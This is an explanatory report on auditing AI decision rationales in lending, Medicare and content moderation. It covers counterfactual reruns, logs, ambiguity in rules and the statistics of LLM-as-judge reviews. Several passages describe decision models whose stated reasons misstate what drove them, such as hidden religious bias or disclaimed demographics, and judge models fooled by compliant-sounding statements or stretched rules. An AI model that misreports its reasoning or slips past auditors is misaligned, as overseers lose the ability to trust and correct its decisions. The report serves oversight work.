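Comparing past cases could reveal the pattern, but only if there are many cases. If about half of all applicants get a loan, a simple comparison needs roughly 2,900 applicants in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3.7-percentage-point difference in approval rates. Matching applicants on income, debt and savings helps to rule out other explanations, but it cannot account for differences that the lender did not record. Any gap that remains is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not prove discrimination.

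### Changing one fact and rerunning the decision

An operator with access to the decision model can test this more directly by changing one fact in the file, keeping the rule the same, and running the model again to see whether that fact affects the decision. The previous section's tests instead changed the rule to see whether the auditor applied it.

The operator should test whether the rationale cites reasons that did not affect the decision or omits ones that did. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the rationale cites a high debt ratio but lowering the ratio makes no difference, the stated reason is suspect. The operator should also change facts that the rationale omits, such as the applicant's name or the style of her letter. If changing one of them alters the outcome,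 the rationale may have left out a reason.

A stated reason can matter even if changing it doesn't change the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that an assertion is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer the same. But an applicant might have both excessive debts and a recent bankruptcy, either of which would justify refusal. Removing just one would leave the decision unchanged, so the test would wrongly count both as irrelevant. The operator should therefore also remove them together.

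Chance is another problem. To test one fact across many applications, Arcuschin and colleagues create two versions of each application and count the decisions that differ. If the model approves *b* applications only with the fact and *c* only without it, the evidence for an effect is approximately:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

When the fact has no effect, *z* rarely falls outside −2 to 2. Testing many facts requires a stricter threshold, because some will appear to matter by chance. The published results for religion imply that Claude Sonnet 4's decision flipped in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, with about 220 flips favouring the minority religion and 130 going the other way. That gives a *z* of almost 5, which is strong evidence of an overall effect. But with so many flips in the opposite direction, one reversed decision does not show that religion determined that applicant's result.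 To test a single case, the operator has to run each version many times, as in the invented example.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by planting biases in a model. The method found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. It can test only factors that a person or another model proposes. An edit can also change more than intended, and a quality check for this problem removed 42 per cent of the candidate factors.

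Their definition counts a factor as mentioned even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics had influenced the decision anyway, a rationale audit using this definition would miss it, although a false denial is more misleading than silence. An operator should test the factors that a rationale disclaims as well as those it omits.

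Reruns are cheap enough for regular use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that edits a prompt, collects 30 responses to each version and looks for the cause of an unexpected behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed two misleading variables, the error appeared in only one of 30. An investigation cost about $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study. That is a trivial expense for a disputed loan, though too expensive to repeat for millions of moderation decisions.

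The same study shows that careful reading is not a substitute for testing the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts from a smaller model and predicted whether edits would change its behaviour. Its predictions were correct for 73 per cent of the edits that did and 74 per cent of those that did not, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Three tools for interpreting the smaller model's internal activity did not improve Opus's predictions. The models studied mostly answered without visible reasoning, and the tasks were not legal decisions, so an auditor with a full rationale might do better or worse.

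Asking the decision model itself doesn't make the reasons for its decision easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did when trained on the same data, so they found no sign that a model had special access to what caused it.

### Logs and source records

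Logs can settle some questions that neither reading the rationale nor rerunning the model can. The most useful log contains the exact prompt, every document the decision model received, the model's version and settings, and the time of each step. If the applicant's savings never reached the model, any claim in the rationale that the model weighed them is false. Similarly, the style of her letter cannot have influenced the decision if the model never received the letter. But a record that the model received a document does not prove that the model relied on it.

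Logs matter especially when several systems contribute to a decision. Suppose a scoring program rejects the applicant because she recently moved house, and a language model then writes a persuasive notice citing her debts. The CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to come from the component she failed. Rerunning the language model would test the wrong system, because the program had already refused her. The log would show that the program made the decision, and the lender could then check its scoring factors.

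To check the facts themselves, the reviewer has to go back to the source, for example by comparing the income in the file with a payslip or asking the credit bureau whose loan it recorded. The reviewer should get this evidence directly, as with the nursing facility records. Checking a random sample of decisions, including approvals, would show how often the decision model receives false information, which no test of its reasoning can measure.

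## What happens when the standard calls for judgement

A reviewer can have accurate records and a faithful rationale and still face a question that the rule leaves open. If a park bans vehicles, the ban plainly covers cars, but reasonable people could disagree about a child's electric scooter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the park rule to argue that general words have a core of settled cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of cases where more than one reading is reasonable. The wording alone doesn't settle a case in the penumbra, so whoever decides it has to choose a reading, which they can defend by pointing to the rule's purpose.

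Another legal philosopher, Ronald Dworkin, objected that legal principles still bind a judge in such cases, so one answer may be better than the rest. Whichever view is right, an auditor faces the same difficulty, because two competent reviewers can reach different results from the same text.

If an auditor may return only one verdict, its verdict on the scooter will look just like its verdict on the car. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), the reader then loses the rival readings, the fact that the case was borderline, and the value judgement behind the choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while a vague term such as "tall" has one meaning without a sharp boundary.

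The Medicare rule contains both ambiguous terms and questions of degree. "Daily" could mean seven days a week or every working day, and section 409.34 defines the term. But no definition could settle for every patient whether a drop in blood pressure is serious enough to need a therapist.

The specimen prompt does not cover such questions. It requires the rationale to use a correct reading of the rule and allows reasonable findings of fact. But whether a scooter counts as a vehicle is not a fact in the file, and the rule has no single correct reading on this point. The prompt therefore needs an instruction for terms that the rule leaves open.

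### How much rule detail helps

Fuller rules can reduce the number of marginal cases. O'Herlihy and Català tested this on 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, whose moderators have refined their rules for over a decade. The researchers audited each decision three times with the same auditor model, changing only the amount of rule text.

| Rule text given to the auditor | Opposite outcome also supportable | Defensible | Number indefensible |
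|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% | 97.4% | 962 |
| Headings with short descriptions and examples | 8.8% | 98.0% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% | 98.1% | 722 |

The short descriptions produced most of the fall in ambiguity. The effect was strongest for removals, where the ambiguous share fell from 32.0 to 10.2 per cent with the short descriptions and stayed there with the full text. It is often unclear from a heading alone whether a rule authorises a removal, whereas an approval does not need a rule to authorise it.

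O'Herlihy and Català conclude that vague rules make decisions ambiguous rather than indefensible. That is broadly right, but while the share of defensible decisions changed little, the number the auditor rejected fell by a quarter. That drop of 240 decisions matters to an operator who has a person review every rejection.

The experiment doesn't show that the auditor's added certainty was justified, because nobody checked its new grades against correct ones. The full text also contains exceptions, so it changes what the rules permit as well as how precisely they are worded. And a community with vaguer rules might have no fuller text to supply.

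The result suggests starting an auditor prompt with the rule and a short explanation of each element, with an example or two. The prompt still has to include the exceptions, even if they reduce ambiguity only slightly on average.

O'Herlihy and Català did not vary the number of precedents, so their experiment does not show how many to include. Adding more may not help. In *LAMUS* (2026), a study of how models classify legal arguments in US court opinions, adding worked examples to the prompt made most models less accurate. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, fell from 65 to 46 per cent. The result is still a good reason to add precedents a few at a time and keep only those that improve the auditor's findings on cases with known answers.

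### Promotions that sound compliant

Some standards are vague even when read in full. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", but a promotion that includes every required warning can still mislead. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested models on these two principles with Principle-Bench, a set of 168 invented scenarios about cryptoasset promotions. The set has 100 ordinary scenarios, 30 paraphrases, 10 borderline cases, and 28 scenarios with added statements that point towards the wrong verdict without changing the right one. The main judge was gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the second judge was Kimi K2.6, from a different model family.

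| Measure | "Fair, clear and not misleading" | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge's accuracy, ordinary scenarios | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Main judge's accuracy, added statements | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Agreement between judges (kappa), ordinary scenarios | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between judges (kappa), added statements | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Under the Consumer Duty, the added statements were short factual claims that sounded compliant, such as one about a client's ability to bear losses. The judge gave them too much weight and passed promotions it should have failed. Sarkar calls it "compliance theatre" when a firm adopts the right phrases without changing its practice.

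Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two auditors agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each returns each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two auditors each pass 80 of 100 decisions and agree on 70. They would agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is only about 0.06. If each passed 50 and they agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.40.

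The kappa of 0.16 is weaker evidence than Sarkar claims for a fault in the model rather than the benchmark. The judges agreed only moderately on the Consumer Duty before Sarkar added anything, and debatable labels would also make them disagree. Kappa also doesn't show which judge was right.

The samples are small too. An accuracy of 0.27 fits four right answers out of 15, in which case the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.52. One changed verdict could move kappa by roughly 0.1. Sarkar set the marking criteria before scoring, but no outside expert checked the labels, and the model used as the main judge also wrote the scenarios.

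Part of the failure may also come from the format. A judge that sees only a scenario cannot check the factual claims in it. An auditor of rationales has the case file, and the specimen prompt tells it not to treat the rationale as evidence. This should help, but the designer needs to test it with unsound rationales that contain reassuring statements the file does not support.

The judge's stated confidence was also unreliable, differing from its actual accuracy by 0.22 to 0.27 on average. A statistical correction fitted on 20 ordinary scenarios reduced the gap to between 0.04 and 0.10. This kind of correction offers no assurance about cases written to mislead the auditor.

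### Real rules outside their scope

A rationale can also mislead an auditor by stretching a genuine rule beyond its proper scope. Of the 77 rationales to which O'Herlihy and Català had given false grounds, their audit missed about 30 per cent, all of this kind. (They elsewhere count 39 of the 77 as undetected, which is about half, without explaining the difference.)

All the cases the audit missed were approvals of posts that should have been removed. About three-quarters involved rules on subjective matters, compared with half of the cases the audit caught. A few came from bilingual communities where the post was in a language the stored precedents did not cover.

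The study's stability signal was higher on average for the missed cases (0.80) than for unaltered ones (0.74), so an operator who sent only low-scoring decisions to a person would have overlooked many of the missed cases.

O'Herlihy and Català suggest checking whether a rule's actual scope supports the step from the citation to the verdict. The upper rungs of the citation ladder include this check. It works well where the limits are explicit, as in the Medicare provision that begins "In the home health setting". With a subjective rule, the scope may also be open to judgement, and the auditor then has to make the same judgement that the false rationale relied on.

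### The same dispute in nine wordings

An auditor's reading of an open term may also depend on the wording of the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, asking whether the policy covered the loss. It worded each question nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or asking whether the person was *not* covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer under every wording.

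Some wordings were hard even for people, such as asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, models gave a unanimous answer only 33 per cent of the time. Three of the models gave the same answer to the basic question in all 138 disputes, so their verdicts carried no information about the case.

GPT-4 matched human readers best. Its answers predicted the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". The 83 per cent is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between yes and no. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered.

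These models are old, and the researchers deliberately focused on ones with little training beyond reading text and following instructions. Newer work is more encouraging about stability. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 relatively steady across wordings when it reasoned first, though its answers still did not track human readings well. However, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that commercial models with a reasoning step could change their prediction of who should win a case even when the prompt stayed the same.

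*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) offers a useful test for harmful instability: only legally material changes should be able to alter the outcome. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" is irrelevant. But a steady answer can also be a problem, because an auditor that always gives the same verdict on the electric scooter will hide that the rule allows a different one.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) are more optimistic. In *Generative Gap Filling*, they hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked lay people, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, lawyers 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent of the time. The design is clever because the predictions could be checked against what the parties had written, but there is usually no such answer where a regulation's meaning is in doubt.

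Their results also show where an auditor might go wrong. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the contract's wording. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, though they still beat every human group on those terms. An auditor that relied on what regulations normally provide would likewise be least reliable on unusual exceptions.

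Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about what counts as a "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and human answers. This doesn't prove that the two match, and the survey may have been in GPT-4o's training data, since it was public years before the model existed. For borderline terms, the method has the advantage of returning a spread of opinion instead of a single verdict. It suits words that a regulation uses in their ordinary sense, but not terms like "skilled services", for which the Medicare regulation sets its own criteria.

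### Worked examples from the regulator

A regulator's worked examples can legitimately narrow the margin for judgement, because the regulator has the authority to say how its rule applies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest asking a model whether a new case is more like an example the rule allows or one it prohibits, and why. For the man with Parkinson's disease, the auditor could compare his exercises with one official example of therapy that needs a therapist and one of therapy that doesn't.

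Examples take expert time to write, and someone has to review them after each amendment. They can also encourage an auditor to match phrases. The main judge in Principle-Bench had a full set of examples in its prompt, and the misleading statements that Sarkar added echoed those examples. Pairs of examples that sound alike but have opposite outcomes are therefore more useful than a list of model answers, especially if each pair identifies the fact that made the difference.

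An organisation's own past decisions are a poor substitute, because they reflect the staff's habits as well as the rule.

### A finding that both outcomes are reasonable

The designer can also let the auditor report that a case lies in the margin. The specimen prompt would need an addition such as this:

> If the rule leaves a term open and no official guidance settles it, accept any reasonable application that the rationale explains. If the decision is supported, state whether the rule and the file could also reasonably support the opposite outcome. Answer "yes" only if you can write out the full argument for the opposite outcome, citing a provision or document for each step.

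The auditor would return "supported" for the revised Medicare rationale, which relies on the aide's two uneventful sessions, and then set out the opposing argument from the therapist's note. The original rationale would still fail.

With this addition, the auditor assesses the opposite outcome only after finding the decision supported, which avoids the Reddit study's problem of counting plain errors as ambiguity.

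An auditor can easily use this finding to avoid deciding any hard case. Requiring it to give the full opposing argument makes that more difficult. The calibration set should include hard cases that have one right answer. It should also include cases on which qualified people disagree. Several people should label these independently, because readers of a contract tend to overestimate how many others share their interpretation, as Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues found in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*.

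A more serious problem is that two patients with the same condition could receive opposite decisions, and both would pass the audit. Auditing a single file can't reveal this inconsistency, so the operator has to compare cases that received this finding.

### Several auditors

Running auditors from different model families can reveal doubt that a single auditor's verdict does not show. If each of two auditors misses 30 per cent of false grounds, both will miss 9 per cent if their errors are independent and 30 per cent if they make the same mistakes. Real pairs probably fall somewhere between. Sending a decision to a person whenever either auditor flags it also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound decisions, the combined rate would be 19 per cent if these errors were also independent. Using two auditors also costs about twice as much.

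A majority vote would reduce the false alarms, but it would make a three-to-two split look like an ordinary pass, so it is better to keep the split and treat it as a sign of doubt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a variant for content policies that needs fewer resources, in which one model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy. Inconsistent verdicts go to the people who write the policy, who can clarify it.

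Agreement between auditors is less informative than disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that if every judge model reads a contested principle the same way, their agreement gives a false impression that only one reading is possible.

### Referral to a person

Someone still has to decide the cases that the auditors flag. In the rule-detail experiment, the auditor marked about 6,800 of the r/AskReddit decisions as ambiguous when it had only the rule headings, and about 3,300 when it had short descriptions. If each ambiguous decision takes five minutes to review, the descriptions would save roughly 290 hours, so clarifying the rule is often the easiest first step.

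The component that might be fooled should not be the only one deciding which cases to refer. In one of Sarkar's designs, a keyword counter handled the promotions it could classify with high confidence and passed the rest to a language model. When Sarkar added misleading statements under the "fair, clear and not misleading" principle, the design got every case wrong, because the counter gave wrong answers with high confidence and so never passed the cases to the model. An operator can avoid this by referring a share of the decisions that depend on judgement, regardless of what the auditor finds.

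The reviewer should receive the competing arguments, each with its evidence, and record the reasons for choosing one. Those records can help keep later decisions consistent, but they don't have the authority of a regulator's examples. A health plan's physician can decide whether one patient needs a therapist, but if the plan feeds many such decisions back into the auditor's prompt, it will gradually replace the regulation with its own version. The plan should instead send recurring questions to the regulator and mark its own precedents as provisional until the regulator answers.

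## How the auditor's errors compare with those of human reviewers

The people who review flagged cases also make mistakes. To compare their errors with the auditor model's, an operator needs a set of real decisions with the correct finding for each, which usually means having experts label a random sample. The calibration cases are unsuitable because the designer chose many of them for being difficult, and an error rate on near misses is a poor estimate of the error rate on an ordinary month's decisions.

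The experts should label the decisions without seeing the auditor's findings and apply the same standard of review as the auditor. If the prompt tells the auditor to accept any reasonable finding of fact but an expert decides each case afresh, the expert will mark some sound decisions as failures, and the auditor will be wrongly counted as having missed them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

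Here, a decision is a failure if its rationale does not support it under the chosen standard of review. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the auditor either flags or passes each decision.

| Measure | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of failures that the auditor flags | 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of sound decisions that the auditor passes | 0.95 |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 0.40 |

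Studies differ over which outcome they call "positive", so the same label can mean opposite things in different studies. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2023), an early test on data from the accounting firm PwC Germany, counted a correctly detected breach as a "true negative". Llama-2 70B was best at detecting breaches, while GPT-4 did best across a broad variety of conditions. An operator who relied on a single overall score could easily have picked the wrong model for finding breaches.

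In the worked case, the auditor flags 800 of 10,000 decisions. The true failure rate is not 8 per cent, because some flags are wrong and some failures get through. If *f* is the share flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the failure rate *θ* is:

$$\theta = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.04$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. A failure rate of 4 per cent gives these numbers:

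| | Failures | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Passed | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Most of the flags are wrong even though the auditor passes 95 per cent of sound decisions, because there are 24 sound decisions for every failure. The flags are still useful because a reviewer who works through them finds one failure in every two or three files, compared with one in 25 when choosing files at random.

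Overall accuracy is a poor summary of this auditor's performance. The auditor judges 94.4 per cent of the decisions correctly, but a program that passed every decision would judge 96 per cent correctly.

### How certain the estimate is

The sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of expert labels, so the corrected rate is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

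$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of audited decisions, *m*₀ the number of sound decisions the experts labelled and *m*₁ the number of failures they labelled. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

A random sample of 500 decisions would contain about 20 failures and 480 sound decisions. The margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points, so the true number of failures among the 10,000 decisions could plausibly be between about 120 and 680. Auditing more decisions would barely narrow this range, because the number audited accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variance.

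Roughly four-fifths of the variance in the corrected failure rate comes from the specificity. The corrected rate would be 1.4 per cent if the specificity were 0.93 and 6.5 per cent if it were 0.97. The sensitivity affects the rate less, but the estimate of it from this sample is imprecise. An auditor that catches 16 of 20 failures could have a true sensitivity from about 58 to 92 per cent.

If the 500 labels are a random sample of the decisions under audit, the operator has better options than the correction:

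| How the operator uses 500 expert labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correct the auditor's flag rate | ±2.8 points |
| Count the failures in the sample and ignore the auditor | ±1.7 points |
| Count the failures, then adjust using the auditor's flags | ±1.5 points |
| Label 150 flagged and 350 passed decisions, and weight the results | ±1.1 points |

Simple counting works better than the correction here because failures are rare and the auditor raises too many false alarms. Lee and colleagues find that the correction does better only if the judge is accurate and the rate is not too close to 0 or 100 per cent. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

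The adjustment in the third row is a method called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes as:

$$\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{sample}})$$

The estimate starts from *ȳ*, the failure rate in the expert sample, and corrects for chance differences between the sample and the full set of decisions. Suppose the experts find failures in 4 per cent of the sample, and the auditor flags 9 per cent of the sample but only 8 per cent of all decisions. The sample probably contains a higher share of failures than the full set, so the estimate should come down. With the best weight *λ* for this auditor, about 0.39, the estimate falls to 3.6 per cent.

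The last row has the smallest margin, but that margin is rough because the experts would find only about three failures among the 350 passed decisions. The estimate of how many failures the auditor misses depends on the same few cases, and only more labels can make it precise.

### Reusing the error rates

The correction is more attractive when an operator labels one sample and reuses the measured error rates for several months. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the failure rate changes, as long as the auditor's sensitivity and specificity do not. Methods such as PPI++ can be biased when the labels come from an earlier period with a different failure rate.

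The auditor's sensitivity and specificity can easily change when the operator replaces the decision model. Suppose a new model fails in 6 per cent of cases instead of 4, but writes more persuasive rationales, so the auditor's sensitivity drops to 0.50. The auditor flags 7.7 per cent of decisions. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 3.6 per cent, so the new model appears better than the old one.

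Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges graded answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1 and a judge that guesses has a *J* of 0. The auditor in the worked case has a *J* of 0.75. One of Fiedler's judges, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

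The correction divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies any mismatch. In Fiedler's simulations, when the judge's *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse comparison than the raw scores. An operator should therefore label a new sample whenever the decision model changes, rather than assume the old error rates still hold because a small sample shows no clear difference.

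### How reliable the experts are

These calculations assume that the experts are right. When failures are rare, even a low rate of expert error can greatly distort the auditor's measured sensitivity. Suppose the experts overlook 10 per cent of failures and wrongly fault 3 per cent of sound decisions. If they labelled all 10,000 decisions, they would report 648 failures instead of the actual 400, and 288 of those 648 would be sound decisions. The auditor's sensitivity would appear to be about 47 per cent instead of 80 per cent, assuming that its errors are unrelated to theirs.

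Actual reviewers may disagree far more than this. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in which the health department of King County, Washington, assigned half its food safety inspectors to peer review. For about four months, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants and other businesses in pairs. They scored violations separately and then discussed the differences.

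According to Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, paired inspectors who saw the same kitchen at the same time cited major items of the health code differently in 60 per cent of inspections, even when they agreed about the food risks. Two people can evidently agree on the facts and still apply different provisions, which is the kind of difference a rationale audit is supposed to examine.

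Across more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors carried out alone, the peer review programme increased the violations they detected and scored by 17 to 19 per cent. This suggests that inspectors had been missing or excusing many violations, although it doesn't show that every additional citation was right. The programme also seemed to make inspectors more consistent, but substantial differences between them remained.

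Ho cites even wider variation elsewhere. In a study of forty nuclear inspectors, individual inspectors detected between under 10 per cent and over 60 per cent of violations. These percentages measure sensitivity, so at least some trained inspectors did much worse than the auditor in the worked case. Among New York immigration judges who had each heard over a hundred cases, one granted asylum in 6 per cent of cases and another in 91 per cent. Offices assign these cases without regard to merit, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain most of that gap.

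A second layer of human review does not necessarily fix the problem. For years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection to compare reviewed and unreviewed cases among nearly 600,000.

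The review had no appreciable effect on how many decisions veterans appealed or how many a court reversed. The Board also used the reviews to measure its own accuracy, and Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that meeting its accuracy target interfered with correcting errors. The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94 per cent for 2018. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from Stanford's economic policy institute, strongly disputes that figure.

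A health plan that audits its own denials could make the same mistake. If managers earn credit for a low failure rate, the people who label the sample have a reason to let doubtful rationales pass. The auditor would then seem to raise too many false alarms.

### Models compared directly with people

For a University of Washington thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) built a tool that audits how well organisations govern their AI systems. A language model read documents from three invented organisations and scored each organisation from 0 to 5 on 30 requirements, such as human oversight and privacy. A graduate student with experience of security audits and an industry practitioner with experience of compliance audits then scored the same 90 items without seeing the model's scores.

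The two human reviewers agreed with each other on 72.2 per cent of the items, and the model agreed with their consensus on 81.1 per cent. These figures measure agreement differently, so they don't show that the model agreed with the reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. The first appears to count only identical scores. The second counts any model score within half a point of the reviewers' average, so if they gave 3 and 4, a model score of either 3 or 4 counted as agreement.

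The human reviewers' scores would do much better on the second measure. The two reviewers differed by more than one point on only two items, so each was within half a point of their average on the other 88, which is 97.8 per cent agreement. This comparison favours the reviewers, because each reviewer's score makes up half of the average. A fair test would compare the model's score with each reviewer's score separately and count only exact matches.

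The study has other weaknesses. Both assessors knew Bhaladhare and had seen the expected range of scores for each item, which could have made them agree more with each other and with the tool. The thesis also gives two different model scores, 2.8 and 4.0 out of 5, for the same group of governance requirements at one organisation. The results are a reason to try a model as a first reader, but they don't show that the model matches an experienced auditor.

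In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models that can run on a laptop, as part of a monitoring system called GovLLM. The models checked 49 chatbot exchanges for problems such as manipulation or poor protection of personal data, answering four yes-or-no questions about each. Dussert based the expected answers on guidance from regulators and security bodies, but independent experts have not yet validated them.

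Averaged over three orders of the questions, the models' agreement with the expected answers ranged from 51.5 per cent for Mistral 7B to 69.1 per cent for Phi-4-mini. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent. Each criterion had only nine or ten cases, and Dussert puts the true margin of error per criterion at around 30 percentage points, so the ranking of the models could easily change with more cases.

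Neither study involved practising regulators, and Dussert deliberately chose small models, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 compare with a regulator's staff.

### The order of the questions

Dussert's most useful result for prompt design concerns the order of the four questions:

| Model and criterion | Original order | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, data privacy | 77.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
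| Gemma 3 4B, transparency | 80.0% | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, data privacy | 47.5% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mistral 7B, data privacy | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

For Phi-4-mini, a drop of 25 points means ten fewer right answers out of 40. More than ten answers could have changed, because answers that became right would cancel out some that became wrong. The model also seemed stable when Dussert only reversed the order, so testing a single reordering is not enough.

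Mistral 7B had the same score on each criterion in all three orders but was barely better than chance overall, so a stable auditor can still make the same errors each time.

A rationale auditor could have a similar weakness if its prompt lists the elements of the governing rule in a fixed order. The designer can test for this by rerunning the labelled cases with the elements shuffled and counting how many individual findings change. If the finding on an element changes with the element's position, checking that element in a separate prompt may help.

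Some of the small models also described a violation correctly in their explanation and then answered "compliant". A program can look for such contradictions without knowing the right answer, but a simple keyword search also flags harmless phrases, as Dussert's did with "no unexplained acronyms".

### What each reviewer does better

| | Auditor model | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can check every element of every decision | Usually read a sample, and may forget parts of a long rulebook |
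| Consistency | Applies one prompt throughout, but order and wording can change its findings | Differ from one another, even on identical facts |
| Cost | Mostly expert labels and false alarms | Mostly time spent on each file |
| Evidence | Sees only what the software gives it | Can ask for more where the procedure allows it |
| Typical errors | The same mistake in similar cases | Partly scattered, partly due to shared training and incentives |

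Forgetting can be a significant problem for human reviewers. Ho quotes a study of US nursing home inspectors, who by one count had to enforce more than a thousand regulations. The study concluded that they did not cope and completely forgot some of the standards. An auditor model can check such a list one item at a time, though it may still misread an item.

The software can also prevent the model from reading evidence. In Bhaladhare's first test, the tool sent three Word documents to the model as unreadable code, and the model gave each a low score. Their actual contents deserved scores of 3, 3 and 4 out of 5. A person would have noticed that the files had not opened properly and asked for new copies.

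The two kinds of reviewer can work well together because their errors differ. Suppose people with the error rates assumed above, who overlook 10 per cent of failures and wrongly fault 3 per cent of sound decisions, spend 20 minutes on each file:

| | Failures found | Sound decisions wrongly faulted | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all 10,000 decisions | 360 | 288 | 3,333 |
| People read only the 800 flagged decisions | 288 | 14 | 267 |

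Having people read every decision finds 72 more failures but takes over twelve times as long, or about 43 extra hours for each additional failure. It also produces far more wrong findings, because people mistakenly fault a few of the thousands of sound decisions they read. The figures in the second row are somewhat optimistic, because a decision that misled the auditor may also mislead a person.

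### When one mistake repeats

An auditor model and a team of people can have the same error rate but cause different kinds of harm. Suppose the 80 missed failures in the worked case are all cases where the decision model denied therapy as "maintenance only". The auditor has misread one provision, and the affected patients all have the same kind of condition. If twenty people had missed the same number of failures through tiredness or haste, the errors would probably have affected patients with many different conditions.

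Human reviewers' scattered errors are easier to catch with a second reading, because another person is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same file. Running the same auditor again would mostly repeat its errors, and the consistent results could make the operator more confident in the wrong findings.

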